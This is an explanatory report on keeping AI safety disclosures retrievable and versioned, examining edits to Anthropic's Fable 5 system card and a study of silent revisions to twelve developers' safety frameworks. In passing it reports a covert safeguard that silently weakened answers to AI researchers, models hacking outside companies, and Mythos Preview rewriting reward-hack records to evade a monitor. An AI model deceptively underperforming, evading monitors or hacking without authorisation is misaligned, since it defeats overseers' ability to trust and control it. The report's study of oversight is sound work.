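# Keeping AI safety disclosures permanently retrievable and versioned

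## What AI developers publish about safety, and what a later audit needs

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish which safety tests they ran, what they found, which safeguards they added, and what they intend to do if a future model turns out to be more dangerous. A safety disclosure is any public document in which a developer describes a model's risks, tests or safeguards, or the developer's own safety rules. Developers began publishing these documents voluntarily, and the European Union and California have since made part of the practice a legal requirement.

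Developers also revise these documents, move them to new addresses and sometimes take them down. Much of the revision is sensible, since known errors should be corrected. But people tend to need a safety disclosure most after something has gone wrong, perhaps years after the release, and they then need the text as it stood on a particular day. A document is retrievable if an outsider can obtain it exactly as it stood on that day, and versioned if each fixed state has its own label, date and file.

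### Four kinds of document

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the model card, a short description of a machine-learning model that researchers proposed in 2018, and to later work at Meta that considered risk in the whole product, not just the model. Developers use different names for these reports. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publish system cards. Google mostly publishes model cards, and Microsoft publishes "transparency notes" that serve much the same purpose for its Copilot products.

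System cards are no longer short, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 runs to more than 300 pages, with chapters on chemical and biological weapons, hacking, harmful requests and the model's own conduct. A card mainly describes the model at release. Tom's Guide, in *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, quoted OpenAI as saying that system cards "describe safety metrics at launch", while a separate web page would carry ongoing results. When a model changes later, the developer may add a supplement, so the record for one model can spread over several files. For example, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, an index of its cards, lists an addendum to the GPT-6 Luna card for an update of 29 October 2026.

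A safety framework is a developer's policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with such policies, the earliest from September 2023. OpenAI, for example, commits not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A framework stays in force until the developer replaces it, and all twelve companies say in their frameworks that they expect to revise them. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026.

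Risk reports fall between the framework and the card. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing one every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's publicly deployed models and some internal ones, presents the test results alongside the safeguards, and explains why the company thinks the remaining risk is justified. It describes the situation on a given coverage date, which may be up to 30 days before publication. Outside organisations also publish evaluation reports, which either present their own tests or review a developer's reasoning.

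The usage policy sets out what customers may not do with the service, and Anthropic's adds requirements for high-risk uses. It applies before, during and after any particular release. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine AI providers and found no usage policy that applied to a specific model version; the policies cover the whole service. An auditor can therefore rely only on dates to work out which rules governed a given model.

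These documents depend on one another. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic refers readers to its August 2026 Risk Report to explain increased uncertainty in a risk assessment. An archive that kept the card but lost the report would preserve the conclusion without its reasoning. One page of the card also links to files on three different web hosts.

The readers are just as varied. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how frameworks change, observes that regulators, auditors and the public consult the framework text to find out what a developer has promised. Researchers treat published test results as evidence of how a model behaves. Banks, health services and government bodies can use a card to judge how likely a system is to fail at the job they need it for. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) argues that hospitals, schools and public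 agencies cannot see what changes from one version to the next, partly because developers scatter their documentation across reports, code repositories and blog posts, with versioning that is "ad hoc or entirely absent". Courts would probably be the last to consult these documents, for instance to decide whether a developer's statements about a product were accurate when a customer relied on them.

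### The question a later audit asks

Any auditor needs to know what the developer had said about a given model as of a given date, under which version of its framework, and which model snapshot the evidence described. A model snapshot is one fixed, uniquely named state of a model.

To audit Claude Fable 5 as of 9 June 2026, the date on its system card, an auditor first has to find the original card, because Anthropic edited it two days later. In the original, Anthropic refers to risk tests under two policies, the Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. The right version of the scaling policy is easy to identify because Anthropic (2026) lists the versions and their effective dates on a public page, which shows that version 3.3 took effect on 26 May. The compliance framework is harder to check. Its version 1.2 dates from 8 June, but Anthropic had withdrawn that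 text from the portal that hosts it when Zhu collected the documents. Outsiders can read Anthropic's later summary of what changed in version 1.2 but cannot compare it with the text itself.

The evidence also has to match the product. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying weights (the numbers that training produces), but Fable 5 has extra safeguards, so a test of one may give a misleading picture of the other. Anthropic therefore notes which of the two it tested and states that results come from the final snapshots unless otherwise specified.

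A full answer depends on five conditions, and each can fail in its own way.

1. The document existed by date D. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) rests largely on evidence up to 20 August 2025, but Anthropic went on editing the text after that day, so a customer deciding on 21 August could not have read the published version. The failure here is late publication, or none.
2. An outsider can still obtain it. Version 1.2 of Anthropic's compliance framework fails this test, because the public has the changelog entry and no longer has the text. Such a document is lost to the auditor, even if a copy sits on a company server.
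3. Its version and date are clear. Meta replaced version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework with altered wording and kept the label, so "version 1.1" now refers to two different documents. This is replacement under the same name.
4. Someone can show that the copy is unaltered. If a company produces a five-year-old PDF from its own files in a lawsuit, the other side will want to compare it with a record that the company did not control. Without one, the copy is of uncertain authenticity.
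5. The evidence belongs to a particular model. In the GPT-5 system card, as Abraham and Bucknall point out, OpenAI reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without specifying which dated snapshot, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, produced them. The failure is evidence that nobody can pin to one model.

A library that saves a copy of a document on release day can preserve it even if the developer later deletes or overwrites the original. But it cannot supply a report that the developer never published, or a snapshot name that the developer left out.

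### Changelogs, redlines, hashes and aliases

A changelog is a publisher's list of what changed between versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April 2026, includes a changelog from the following day. In one entry, Anthropic says it removed a quotation that it had attributed to Mythos Preview but that came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. A reader with two differing copies can use the changelog to tell which is later and why it lacks the quotation.

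A changelog is limited to what its publisher chose to write. Zhu gives a small example from Microsoft, which once committed in its framework to an explicit discussion of possible improvements every six months. The revised text commits it to one at least every twelve months. Microsoft's changelog entry, "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", is accurate but omits that the interval doubled.

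A redline is a copy that marks every textual difference between two versions. In a redline of the Microsoft framework, the reader would see "six" struck out and "twelve" in its place. A redline marks a corrected comma the same way as a dropped promise, so the reader has to sort the trivial changes from the important ones. Still, anyone who has both texts can make a redline in minutes with ordinary software, while a changelog isn't enough to reconstruct a missing text. If a preservation scheme could secure only the old texts or the changelogs, it should secure the old texts.

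A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. Zhu recorded one for every framework file in the study. The hash for Meta's original version 1.1 begins 9fa301d, and the hash for the replacement begins 8f88ef3. This shows that the files differ, but only reading both shows that Meta had narrowed the framework's scope, which no longer covered models that merely match the most advanced ones. A hash also changes after a minor correction, as when Google DeepMind re-issued a framework file in February 2025 to fix the spelling of a contributor's surname.

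A matching hash shows that a copy is identical to the file someone hashed earlier, but not who wrote the file or when they published it. Its value in a dispute depends on who recorded the hash, when they recorded it, and whether they could have changed the record since.

An alias is a model name that the provider can point at a newer snapshot, whereas a snapshot name refers to one fixed model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered the alias deepseek-chat since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases behind it over nineteen months. A test result for "deepseek-chat" means little without a date, and even with one the reader needs the release notes to work out which model was tested.

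Consumer products have the same problem. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, with the updated version OpenAI launched on 3 October. Readers can tell the two apart by their dates, but a ChatGPT user that autumn may well have noticed no change of name.

A web address can also work like an alias. The Fable 5 card links to Anthropic's general page for the Responsible Scaling Policy, which lists the newest version first. A reader who follows that link in a few years will have to work out from the effective dates which version Anthropic meant.

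### What the public could read and what the company knew

Public documents are poor evidence of what a developer knew, as opposed to what it said, because developers write some of them in more than one version. Anthropic commits to sharing the full text of each Risk Report with at least 200 employees, a lightly redacted text with all staff who hold its regular clearance, and a redacted text with everyone else. It also commits to disclosing that each public redaction exists. For example, the contents page of the first Risk Report, from February 2026, lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]".

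Outside reviewers may see more than the public does. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns that February report, drew on a text with five passages that the public version omits, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. Even a complete public archive of the February report would therefore lack material that METR read, and Anthropic presumably had more on file than METR saw.

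In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that these filters did not run on chats with its contractors for eleven months, until April 2026. Archived copies from May 2025 can establish what Anthropic was then telling the public about its filters, but not whether anyone at the company knew of the gap, or from what date.

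US legislators faced the same limit that month. A letter of 10 August from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) concerned three incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked outside companies without Anthropic's knowledge, and noted that Anthropic had not released the relevant logs. In a follow-up from the same office, the legislators asked whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of such a risk. A system card could not answer that question, but emails, test logs and internal reviews would, if the company kept them.

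Public archives can establish only what was public at release. Internal records can help show what the company knew, but an auditor can count on finding them only where the company is required to keep them, and current laws differ on this. Even a retained record shows only that someone wrote something down, and often not who read it. To check a public statement against the company's own findings, an auditor needs dated copies of both, and outsiders can obtain only the public statement without the company's help.

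## System cards edited after release: Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's online cards

A developer's public documents may have changed since customers read them on release day. Anthropic published three versions of its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 between 9 and 25 June 2026. Both revised versions still have 9 June on the cover, so a citation of "the system card of 9 June" could refer to any of the three.

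### Three versions of the Fable 5 card

Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports an unusual disclosure on page 13 of the original card. When users asked for help building frontier language models, Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker answers, and Anthropic would not tell them that the answers were weaker.

The programmer Simon Willison copied the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), the day after release. Anthropic named three possible methods: "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". These respectively alter the user's request before the model processes it, push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, and add a small set of retrained weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of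 organisations.

Fable 5's safeguards for hacking, biology and chemistry were visible. When one triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user received a notice.

Researchers objected within hours. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published by Interconnects on release day, asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier for AI research too. The next day, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company had apologised and would make the safeguard visible.

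*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the X posts in which Anthropic gave its reasons for making the safeguard invisible. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so it has to be more robust and takes longer to build. An invisible one could be aimed more narrowly and shipped sooner, with few false alarms. Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff".

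On 11 June Anthropic rewrote the card to match. In the new text, Opus 4.8 handles flagged requests in Anthropic's own apps, and the user learns which model answered. Developers who use the API, the interface for other companies' software, get a refusal and the reason for it unless they have set up a fallback.

Anthropic removed the traffic estimates from the revised card without replacing them. The old figures probably no longer applied, since a company spokesperson had warned Goldman to expect more false positives. But anyone who read only the revised card would not know how many requests the safeguard affected. Anthropic had also written that the original measures "will not affect" most coding work, while in the revised card it wrote that the classifiers "should not impact" most AI development or research.

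In a smaller revision on 25 June, Anthropic repaired a broken link, corrected its description of a test called BenchCAD, and changed the alignment risk rating in the executive summary from "low" to "very low". Alignment risk is the risk that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions and causes serious harm.

| Date of reading | Help with building frontier models | Alignment risk in the summary | Record of changes |
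|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Silently weakened, in about 0.03% of traffic | Presumably "low", as the first changelog lists no change to it | None yet |
| 12 June | Visible switch to Opus 4.8, or a refusal with a reason; no traffic estimate | "Low" | Changelog of 11 June |
| 26 June | As on 12 June | "Very low" | Changelogs of 11 and 25 June |

The correction appears to have fixed an ordinary slip, bringing the summary into line with an assessment that Anthropic had already published. The section on autonomy risks in the 11 June text already gives the risk as "very low", although higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review from the first days after release, also gave the level as "very low". Someone who had saved only the summaries of 12 and 26 June might instead suspect that Anthropic had quietly lowered its risk estimate.

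Neither the card's changelog nor its rewritten safeguards section gives the date the silent version of the safeguard stopped running. In its posts on X, Anthropic said that flagged requests would visibly switch to Opus 4.8 "starting this week", and that part of the API change would follow some days later.

Anthropic then suspended access to both models on 12 June after a US government export-control directive, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page by the software vendor Bike4Mind. The silent safeguard may therefore have been in force for much of Fable 5's first three days. A developer who received a strangely poor answer on 11 June could not tell from the card whether Anthropic had weakened the answer on purpose.

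### What the changelog recovers

Anthropic keeps both changelogs at the front of the 25 June file. A few entries give enough detail for readers to restore the original wording. For example, Anthropic had stated that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at "max effort", and corrected this to "high effort".

Anthropic also corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. A reader of the original version could have attributed those results to Mythos, the model without the extra safeguards.

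Other entries let readers reconstruct only part of the old text. Anthropic records that it removed the word "further" from a paragraph about limits on who uses the model. In the surviving sentence, the company has "mitigations" that "reduce the incentive" for rivals to use Fable 5, and "further" could have preceded either phrase. This edit is minor, but it shows that a seemingly exact entry can leave the old text uncertain.

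The BenchCAD entry is less useful. Anthropic explains that it had described a grading change that the published runs did not yet include, but doesn't say what the change was. It also gives the section number as 8.15.4, which covers multi-agent test methodology, but BenchCAD is in 8.16.4. A reader with both files could find the altered sentences despite the wrong number.

The most serious loss is a footnote to the passage in which Anthropic assesses the risk that its model would undermine research at other AI developers. According to the changelog, the footnote concerned "the alignment properties of models with a prior version of these safeguards", and Anthropic removed it because it was "no longer relevant". That description is fair for someone deciding whether to use the model on 12 June.

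The silent safeguard made Fable 5 do worse work for other AI developers without notifying them, which is uncomfortably close to the risk that the passage assesses. An auditor of the release would want to know whether Anthropic thought the safeguard affected the model's alignment, and on what evidence, but the changelog preserves only the footnote's topic.

Neither the changelog nor any of the three rewritten sections mentions what people had protested about, which was Anthropic's plan to hide the initial safeguard from users. Anthropic describes the new safeguard as one that triggers a fallback to an Opus model. The model welfare chapter still has a section on the initial safeguards, which involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", and it reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. To learn of the plan from Anthropic,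 a reader has to follow the changelog's only link, which leads to a post on X.

Bloggers copied the passage before it changed. Interconnects' quotation starts one paragraph earlier than Willison's, and Willison's continues two sentences further, up to the traffic estimates. The two copies match word for word where they overlap, so an auditor can join them and be fairly confident of the original text, even without the original file.

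People copied the passage only because it was controversial, and they copied just a few paragraphs of a 319-page card. Neither Willison nor Interconnects reproduced the footnote. News quotations are even weaker evidence. Goldman quotes Anthropic as describing "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness", while both bloggers have "interventions that limit". Goldman may have misquoted the card slightly, or the words may come from elsewhere in it. An auditor would need the original to find out.

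### Mythos Preview: a changelog that readers can check

Two months earlier, Anthropic had revised its documents on Claude Mythos Preview just as quickly. It removed the misattributed quotation from the system card the day after publication, and it revised a companion report, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), after three days. The report assesses whether the model might take seriously harmful actions on its own. The report's original of 7 April and revision of 10 April survive as separate files, so readers can check the changelog against both texts.

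One entry concerns a test of how many reward hacks Anthropic's monitoring would catch during training. A reward hack is a way for a model to earn a high score without doing the task properly. Anthropic originally wrote that it had run the monitoring on "a diverse set" of realistic reward hacks. Anthropic's revised *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says that it ran only "a key component" of the monitoring, and no longer describes the set as "diverse".

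The reported results are the same in both files. The monitoring flagged about 90% of the hacks often enough to count as a severe issue. Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite records of detected hacks to make them harder to spot. After a single attempt, every hack still counted as severe. When the model could try up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks no longer counted as severe.

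In both files, Anthropic concludes that its monitoring as a whole gives a strong but imperfect view of reward hacks, although according to the revised file it had tested only one component. The changelog discloses the narrower scope of the test, and a reader who compares the two files can also see that Anthropic did not weaken its conclusion to match.

Another entry is less complete. Anthropic explains that it clarified two passages about future risk so that they cover failures similar to those seen in Mythos Preview, not all future alignment risks. In the old introduction, Anthropic said it would need to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low, and that it had "an achievable path to doing so". In the new one, it claims an achievable path only to "significant improvement".

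The changelog records that Anthropic narrowed the set of risks, but not that it also lowered the goal. In the closing section, Anthropic originally wrote that it saw no fundamental barriers to making progress on mitigations fast enough. It now limits that claim to "current and near-future capability levels", a change the changelog also omits.

These edits probably made the report more accurate, because Anthropic had promised more in the original than it could support. But a reader who relied on the changelog would have missed two of the three ways the company softened its outlook. Readers would also need the original to notice that the revision has 21 numbered footnotes instead of 22, because the changelog lists no removal. The difference may be trivial, since the report repeats the same redaction notice many times and two notices may have merged when the page breaks moved.

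A reader can compare the 11 June and 25 June files of the Fable 5 card in the same way. The 11 June rewrite was much larger, and a reader needs the 9 June file to check its changelog.

### A separate address for each file

Anthropic gives each of these files its own web address. The link a Hacker News user posted to the Fable 5 card at launch led to a PDF whose name is a string of 40 letters and digits. Anthropic's 11 June file has a different address. This helps preservation because uploading a corrected file does not overwrite the old one. A direct link made to the Alignment Risk Update on 7 April still leads to that day's text.

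The names may also help verify copies of the card, since they have the forty-character format of a SHA-1 hash, a common type. If Anthropic's hosting system computes the name from the file, anyone with a supposed copy of the 9 June card could compute its hash and compare it with the address posted that day. A match would be decent evidence that the copy is genuine, even if Anthropic had since taken the file down.

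However, nobody can guess a 40-character name, so a reader who did not save the address in June has to find someone who did. Anthropic's public landing page for the card redirects to a single published PDF, according to Bike4Mind, so readers cannot use it to find the old address. The changelogs do not link to the replaced files either.

The Alignment Risk Update of 7 April contains no notice that a revision exists, so a reader who follows an old link may quote a claim that Anthropic has since narrowed. Keeping the old file at a separate address prevents accidental overwriting, but the company can still delete it at any time.

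The Fable 5 card gives two file addresses for the Mythos Preview system card, one in the welfare chapter and the other in the capabilities chapter. These are probably two versions of the card, but the addresses don't show which is newer. The Fable 5 card also links to the Opus 4.8 card in two ways, to a fixed file in one place and to a landing page in another. If Anthropic revises the Opus 4.8 card, the links may lead to different texts.

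A short public list would fix most of this. It would need only the date and address of each file, with a line on what replaced it. Anthropic already keeps a similar list for its Responsible Scaling Policy. (How developers revise such frameworks is a separate matter.)

### OpenAI's web pages, addenda and running results

OpenAI publishes its recent system cards as web pages on a deployment safety site that also works as an index. Web pages are easier to search than a 319-page PDF, and readers can link to one section. But a publisher normally edits a web page in place, which removes the old text from that address. Saving each edit as a new file, as Anthropic does, at least leaves the old version at its original address.

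OpenAI updated the GPT-5.5 card a day after the model's release. The page now shows the updated text, but early customers may have relied on the original. A dated update note can show that the page changed, but an auditor needs a copy from release day to see exactly how.

OpenAI often publishes a dated addendum when it changes a model after release, as it did for GPT-5 in October 2025 and for GPT-6 Luna a year later. An addendum is better for an auditor than an edit in place, because the original card can stay as it was and the date shows what a customer could have read before the addition. But a reader who finds only the card may not realise that an addendum exists. The index on the deployment safety site solves this problem as long as OpenAI keeps it complete and online.

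In May 2025 OpenAI opened its safety evaluations hub, a web page for the ongoing test results that its system cards leave out. A page that always shows the latest results is a poor historical record, though it is reasonable to keep these results separate from the system cards, since models change while in use and users need recent figures.

Suppose a model correctly refused 95% of harmful requests in May and 91% in September. If OpenAI replaced the first figure with the second, a visitor in October would see 91% and could not tell that the score had fallen. The launch figure would remain in the system card, but any later results that had been replaced would be lost unless someone had saved the page.

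An auditor also can't safely recover old results from newer cards. OpenAI often compares a new model with older ones that are still in service, but it notes that the older models' scores come from their latest versions, so the scores may differ from those published at launch.

If an older model scores lower in a new card than in its own, OpenAI may have changed the model or the test, or the difference may be chance. The new card's comparison is fair for a customer choosing between the two products today, but it can't replace a missing launch result. A card may also fail to identify the exact model that people were using, a problem that affects other developers too.

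### Outside trackers and copies

If a developer does not keep old versions public, outsiders can try to preserve them. ConductAtlas, an independent tracker, logs changes to documents that AI companies publish, including OpenAI's system cards. In principle, such a tracker gives auditors what they most lack, a date and a record that the developer did not control.

ConductAtlas's record of changes to OpenAI's cards should be read with caution. Many of the changes it logged were only to the page's links to related articles. In October 2026 it also withdrew some records because its own text extraction had produced the apparent changes.

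These errors happen because a program that compares web pages has to separate the document from the menus, links and notices around it, and sometimes gets this wrong. A hash of the whole page also changes whenever the website adds a link, even if the document stays the same. A PDF avoids both problems because the file contains only the document.

The number of changes in a tracker's log is poor evidence of how often OpenAI rewrites its cards, so someone has to read each logged difference before drawing a conclusion. Extraction errors could also hide a real edit. A noisy tracker is still more useful than none if it stores the text it fetched, because readers can check the stored copies and discard false alarms. ConductAtlas also deserves credit for withdrawing its mistaken records.

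The ai-system-cards collection, which is independent of the developers and hosted under the GitHub account malob, republishes system cards as web text. This makes them much easier to search than the original PDFs. On 22 June, its copy of Anthropic's card for Fable 5 contained the 11 June text, with the first changelog and the uncorrected "low" in the summary.

Such a copy can be good evidence of what the summary looked like before the correction of 25 June, if the collection keeps it when a newer version arrives. A collection that replaces its copy with each revision loses the earlier versions, just as the developer's own page does. The copy available on 22 June already contained the rewritten safeguard passage, so a visitor could not have read the original there even then. Because the PDF was converted to web text, nobody can match the copy to Anthropic's file by its hash. A reader can compare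 the words, but charts and page numbers may be lost.

Bike4Mind kept a copy of the PDF but stored it privately because the file, at about 26 megabytes, was too large for the company's public code repository. It advises readers to download a fresh copy from Anthropic's landing page, but the version there may differ from the one Bike4Mind archived. The private copy could still be useful in a dispute if someone knew to ask for it.

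### Correcting a card without losing the old text

A developer could fairly reply that correcting documents is good practice. If Anthropic had left the safeguard passage alone, customers on 12 June would have read about a silent safeguard that the company had agreed to replace. Correcting a wrong risk level in the summary or a wrong label on a figure also helps readers. If critics treat every revision as suspicious, developers may leave small errors in place or publish less.

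This is a good argument for correcting cards, and Anthropic deserves credit for dating its changes and listing them at the front. But it is not a reason to make the earlier text hard to find. Anthropic can correct the current card and still keep the old one available, which takes very little work because the file already exists.

Later readers need the old text to understand work based on it. For example, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a report by researchers at a Norwegian institute, who criticise a safeguard that weakens the model without explicitly telling users. Simula published the article after the rewrite of 11 June, without stating which version of the card the researchers used. Someone who checks the criticism against the current card will find a visible safeguard and may conclude that the researchers were careless.

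Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* also relies on the withdrawn wording, but it attributes it to the card published on 9 June, so readers know which version they need, even if they have to search for it.

Keeping the old text can also help the developer. Mowshowitz called the original policy a serious mistake but described the full reversal within 48 hours as "A+ work". Someone who sees only the rewritten card cannot tell how much Anthropic gave up, or how quickly. The old text also protects the company from false suspicion, as with the change from "low" to "very low".

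Readers risk mistaking an old version for the current one, but a clear notice on the old version largely solves this. When Anthropic changed the safeguard, the blog Interconnects put a dated note at the top of its article and left the text of 9 June below it, including the passage that Anthropic had by then removed from its card.

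## Safety frameworks rewritten between versions: a 2026 study of twelve developers

A safety framework stays in force until the developer replaces it, so an auditor who has only the 2026 text may hold a 2025 model to the wrong standard. In September 2026 Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much readers can learn about a revision from the developer's own description of it. On a strict count, developers clearly identified only about a third of the changes that mattered.

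### How Zhu collected the frameworks

Twelve developers have issued a safety framework since the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and Zhu tried to find each version that any of them had made public. The collection lists 43 framework files and 9 companion documents, such as Anthropic's policy on reporting breaches of its rules. Zhu also gathered each developer's account of each revision, which might be a changelog, a redline, a table of versions or an announcement.

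Zhu looked for versions on the developers' own pages, then in their announcements, and then in the capture histories of the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that saves copies of web pages. Zhu used other trackers' lists only as leads and never assumed from a gap in the numbering that a version existed.

Fourteen of the documents came from the Internet Archive rather than the developers. They include both files that Meta published as version 1.1 of its framework, so without the archive, outsiders probably could not have compared the two. Zhu could not retrieve three known documents, all earlier versions of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework.

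For every file retrieved, Zhu stored the original, a plain-text copy, a note of its source and a SHA-256 hash. The collection is public. When a developer replaces a document, Zhu adds the new file and keeps the old one.

### Tracing commitments and counting silent changes

Seven of the developers have at least two labelled versions of their safety frameworks, which gives nineteen pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced twelve of these pairs commitment by commitment, counting as a commitment any statement that binds the developer to a practice, with wording from "must" down to "may".

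For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the developer had kept it, strengthened it, weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu then searched the newer version for commitments that had no counterpart in the older one. Together, these steps produced 710 entries.

A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a test result. New wording with the same force does not count. Dropping an item from a list introduced by "including" is material, but dropping one introduced by "for example" is not. When a commitment became stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu coded it as weakened and flagged it as mixed.

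Zhu then classified each change by how fully the developer's account disclosed it. A change is announced if someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account names the commitment, or the class it belongs to, without giving the direction or substance of the change. It is silent if the account doesn't mention it at all.

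The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the developer's account fails to identify, and it has two forms:

- strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Developers gave some account of the revision in eight of the twelve pairs. These eight pairs contain 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partially announced and 118 silent. The strict rate, which counts both partially announced and silent changes, is 252 of 392, or 64%. The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 30%.

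Microsoft's changelog has an entry about its review schedule but omits that the interval between reviews doubled. Because this is a partial announcement, Zhu counts the change as silent only on the strict reading.

| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
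| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | Itemised | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | Itemised | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
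| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |

### Changes at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases", so that outsiders could test its models more deeply. In the April 2025 version, only a discretionary clause about third-party evaluation remains. None of the twelve numbered items in OpenAI's changelog for that version mentions the change. The promise was in force throughout 2024, but an auditor with only the 2025 text would not know to ask whether OpenAI had kept it.

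OpenAI did disclose at least one unflattering change. In item 11 of the same changelog, it states that it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable ones. Many readers would consider this loosening more important than the one about external access.

Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. In version 2.0, a model reached this threshold if it "can or has been used" to bring about AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0, from September 2025, replaced "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" with "from historical rates". DeepMind said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions of capability levels, so Zhu codes the change as partially announced.

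Zhu emphasises that DeepMind removed the figure "2x". But under Zhu's own rules, anything introduced by "e.g." is only an illustration, so the other edits to the sentence are arguably better evidence of a material change. DeepMind replaced a fixed baseline of 2020 to 2024 with an undefined one. It also removed the words "can or", so on a plain reading, a model that could double the pace of research no longer crosses the threshold if nobody has yet used it that way.

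By 28 March 2025, Meta had replaced version 1.1 of its framework, which was less than two months old, with a different text that was also labelled version 1.1. The new text narrowed the framework's scope and changed the rule on when Meta would refuse to release a model. The original rule depended on whether the model gave significant help towards "a catastrophic outcome", while the replacement refers to "a threat scenario".

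A year later Meta also changed the consequence of a "high" risk rating. Previously, Meta would not release a model with that rating. Under version 2, from April 2026, it may deploy the model once it has strong evidence that its safeguards work. This time Meta announced the change, writing in its changelog that the measure had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". A reader who relied on the changelog would know about the 2026 change to the release rule but not the 2025 one.

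Zhu found nine files that had been replaced under their old labels, and only Meta's contained material changes. The others had corrections such as a repaired link, a tidied table of contents or fixed typography. The change by xAI, which makes the Grok models, is borderline. Two days after publishing its August 2025 framework, xAI removed "AISI", the usual abbreviation for a government AI safety institute, from a list of organisations that had helped identify topics for its biological-weapons filter. Zhu codes this as immaterial because no commitment changed, but an auditor might well want to know whether the institute had objected to being listed.

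### Long accounts, itemised lists and redlines

A developer can describe a revision in continuous prose, usually in an announcement, or in a list. The strict silent rate was 70% for narrative accounts (99 of 142 changes) and 61% for itemised ones (153 of 250). With only eight pairs, a gap of that size could easily be chance. Zhu tried all 56 ways of labelling three pairs "narrative", and 13% produced a gap at least as large.

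Longer accounts of changes don't seem to be much more complete either. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 has more than 14,000 words and clearly identifies 28 of 86 material changes. DeepMind's account of its version 3.1 has 358 words and clearly identifies 14 of 27.

Zhu concludes that the number of separate items matters more than the number of words, because the strict rate tends to fall as items increase (a rank correlation of −0.58) and is less correlated with length (−0.24). This evidence is suggestive at best, since the correlation with items shrinks to −0.13 once the number of items is divided by the number of changes they had to cover.

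Redlines do much better, though partly by definition. Zhu assigns every redlined revision a silent rate of zero because a redline marks every difference in the text. To check this, Zhu traced one redlined revision in full, Anthropic's change from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026, and found five material changes among 61 commitments, all of them marked in the redline.

Anthropic's written description of the same revision was less complete. On its policy page, Anthropic explained two clarifications that it considered insignificant in substance and mentioned "smaller edits for style and clarity elsewhere". Without the redline, two of the five changes would count as silent on the strict reading. One of these changed the comparison that decides when a Risk Report must cover an internal model, and Anthropic did not mention it on the policy page or in the changelog.

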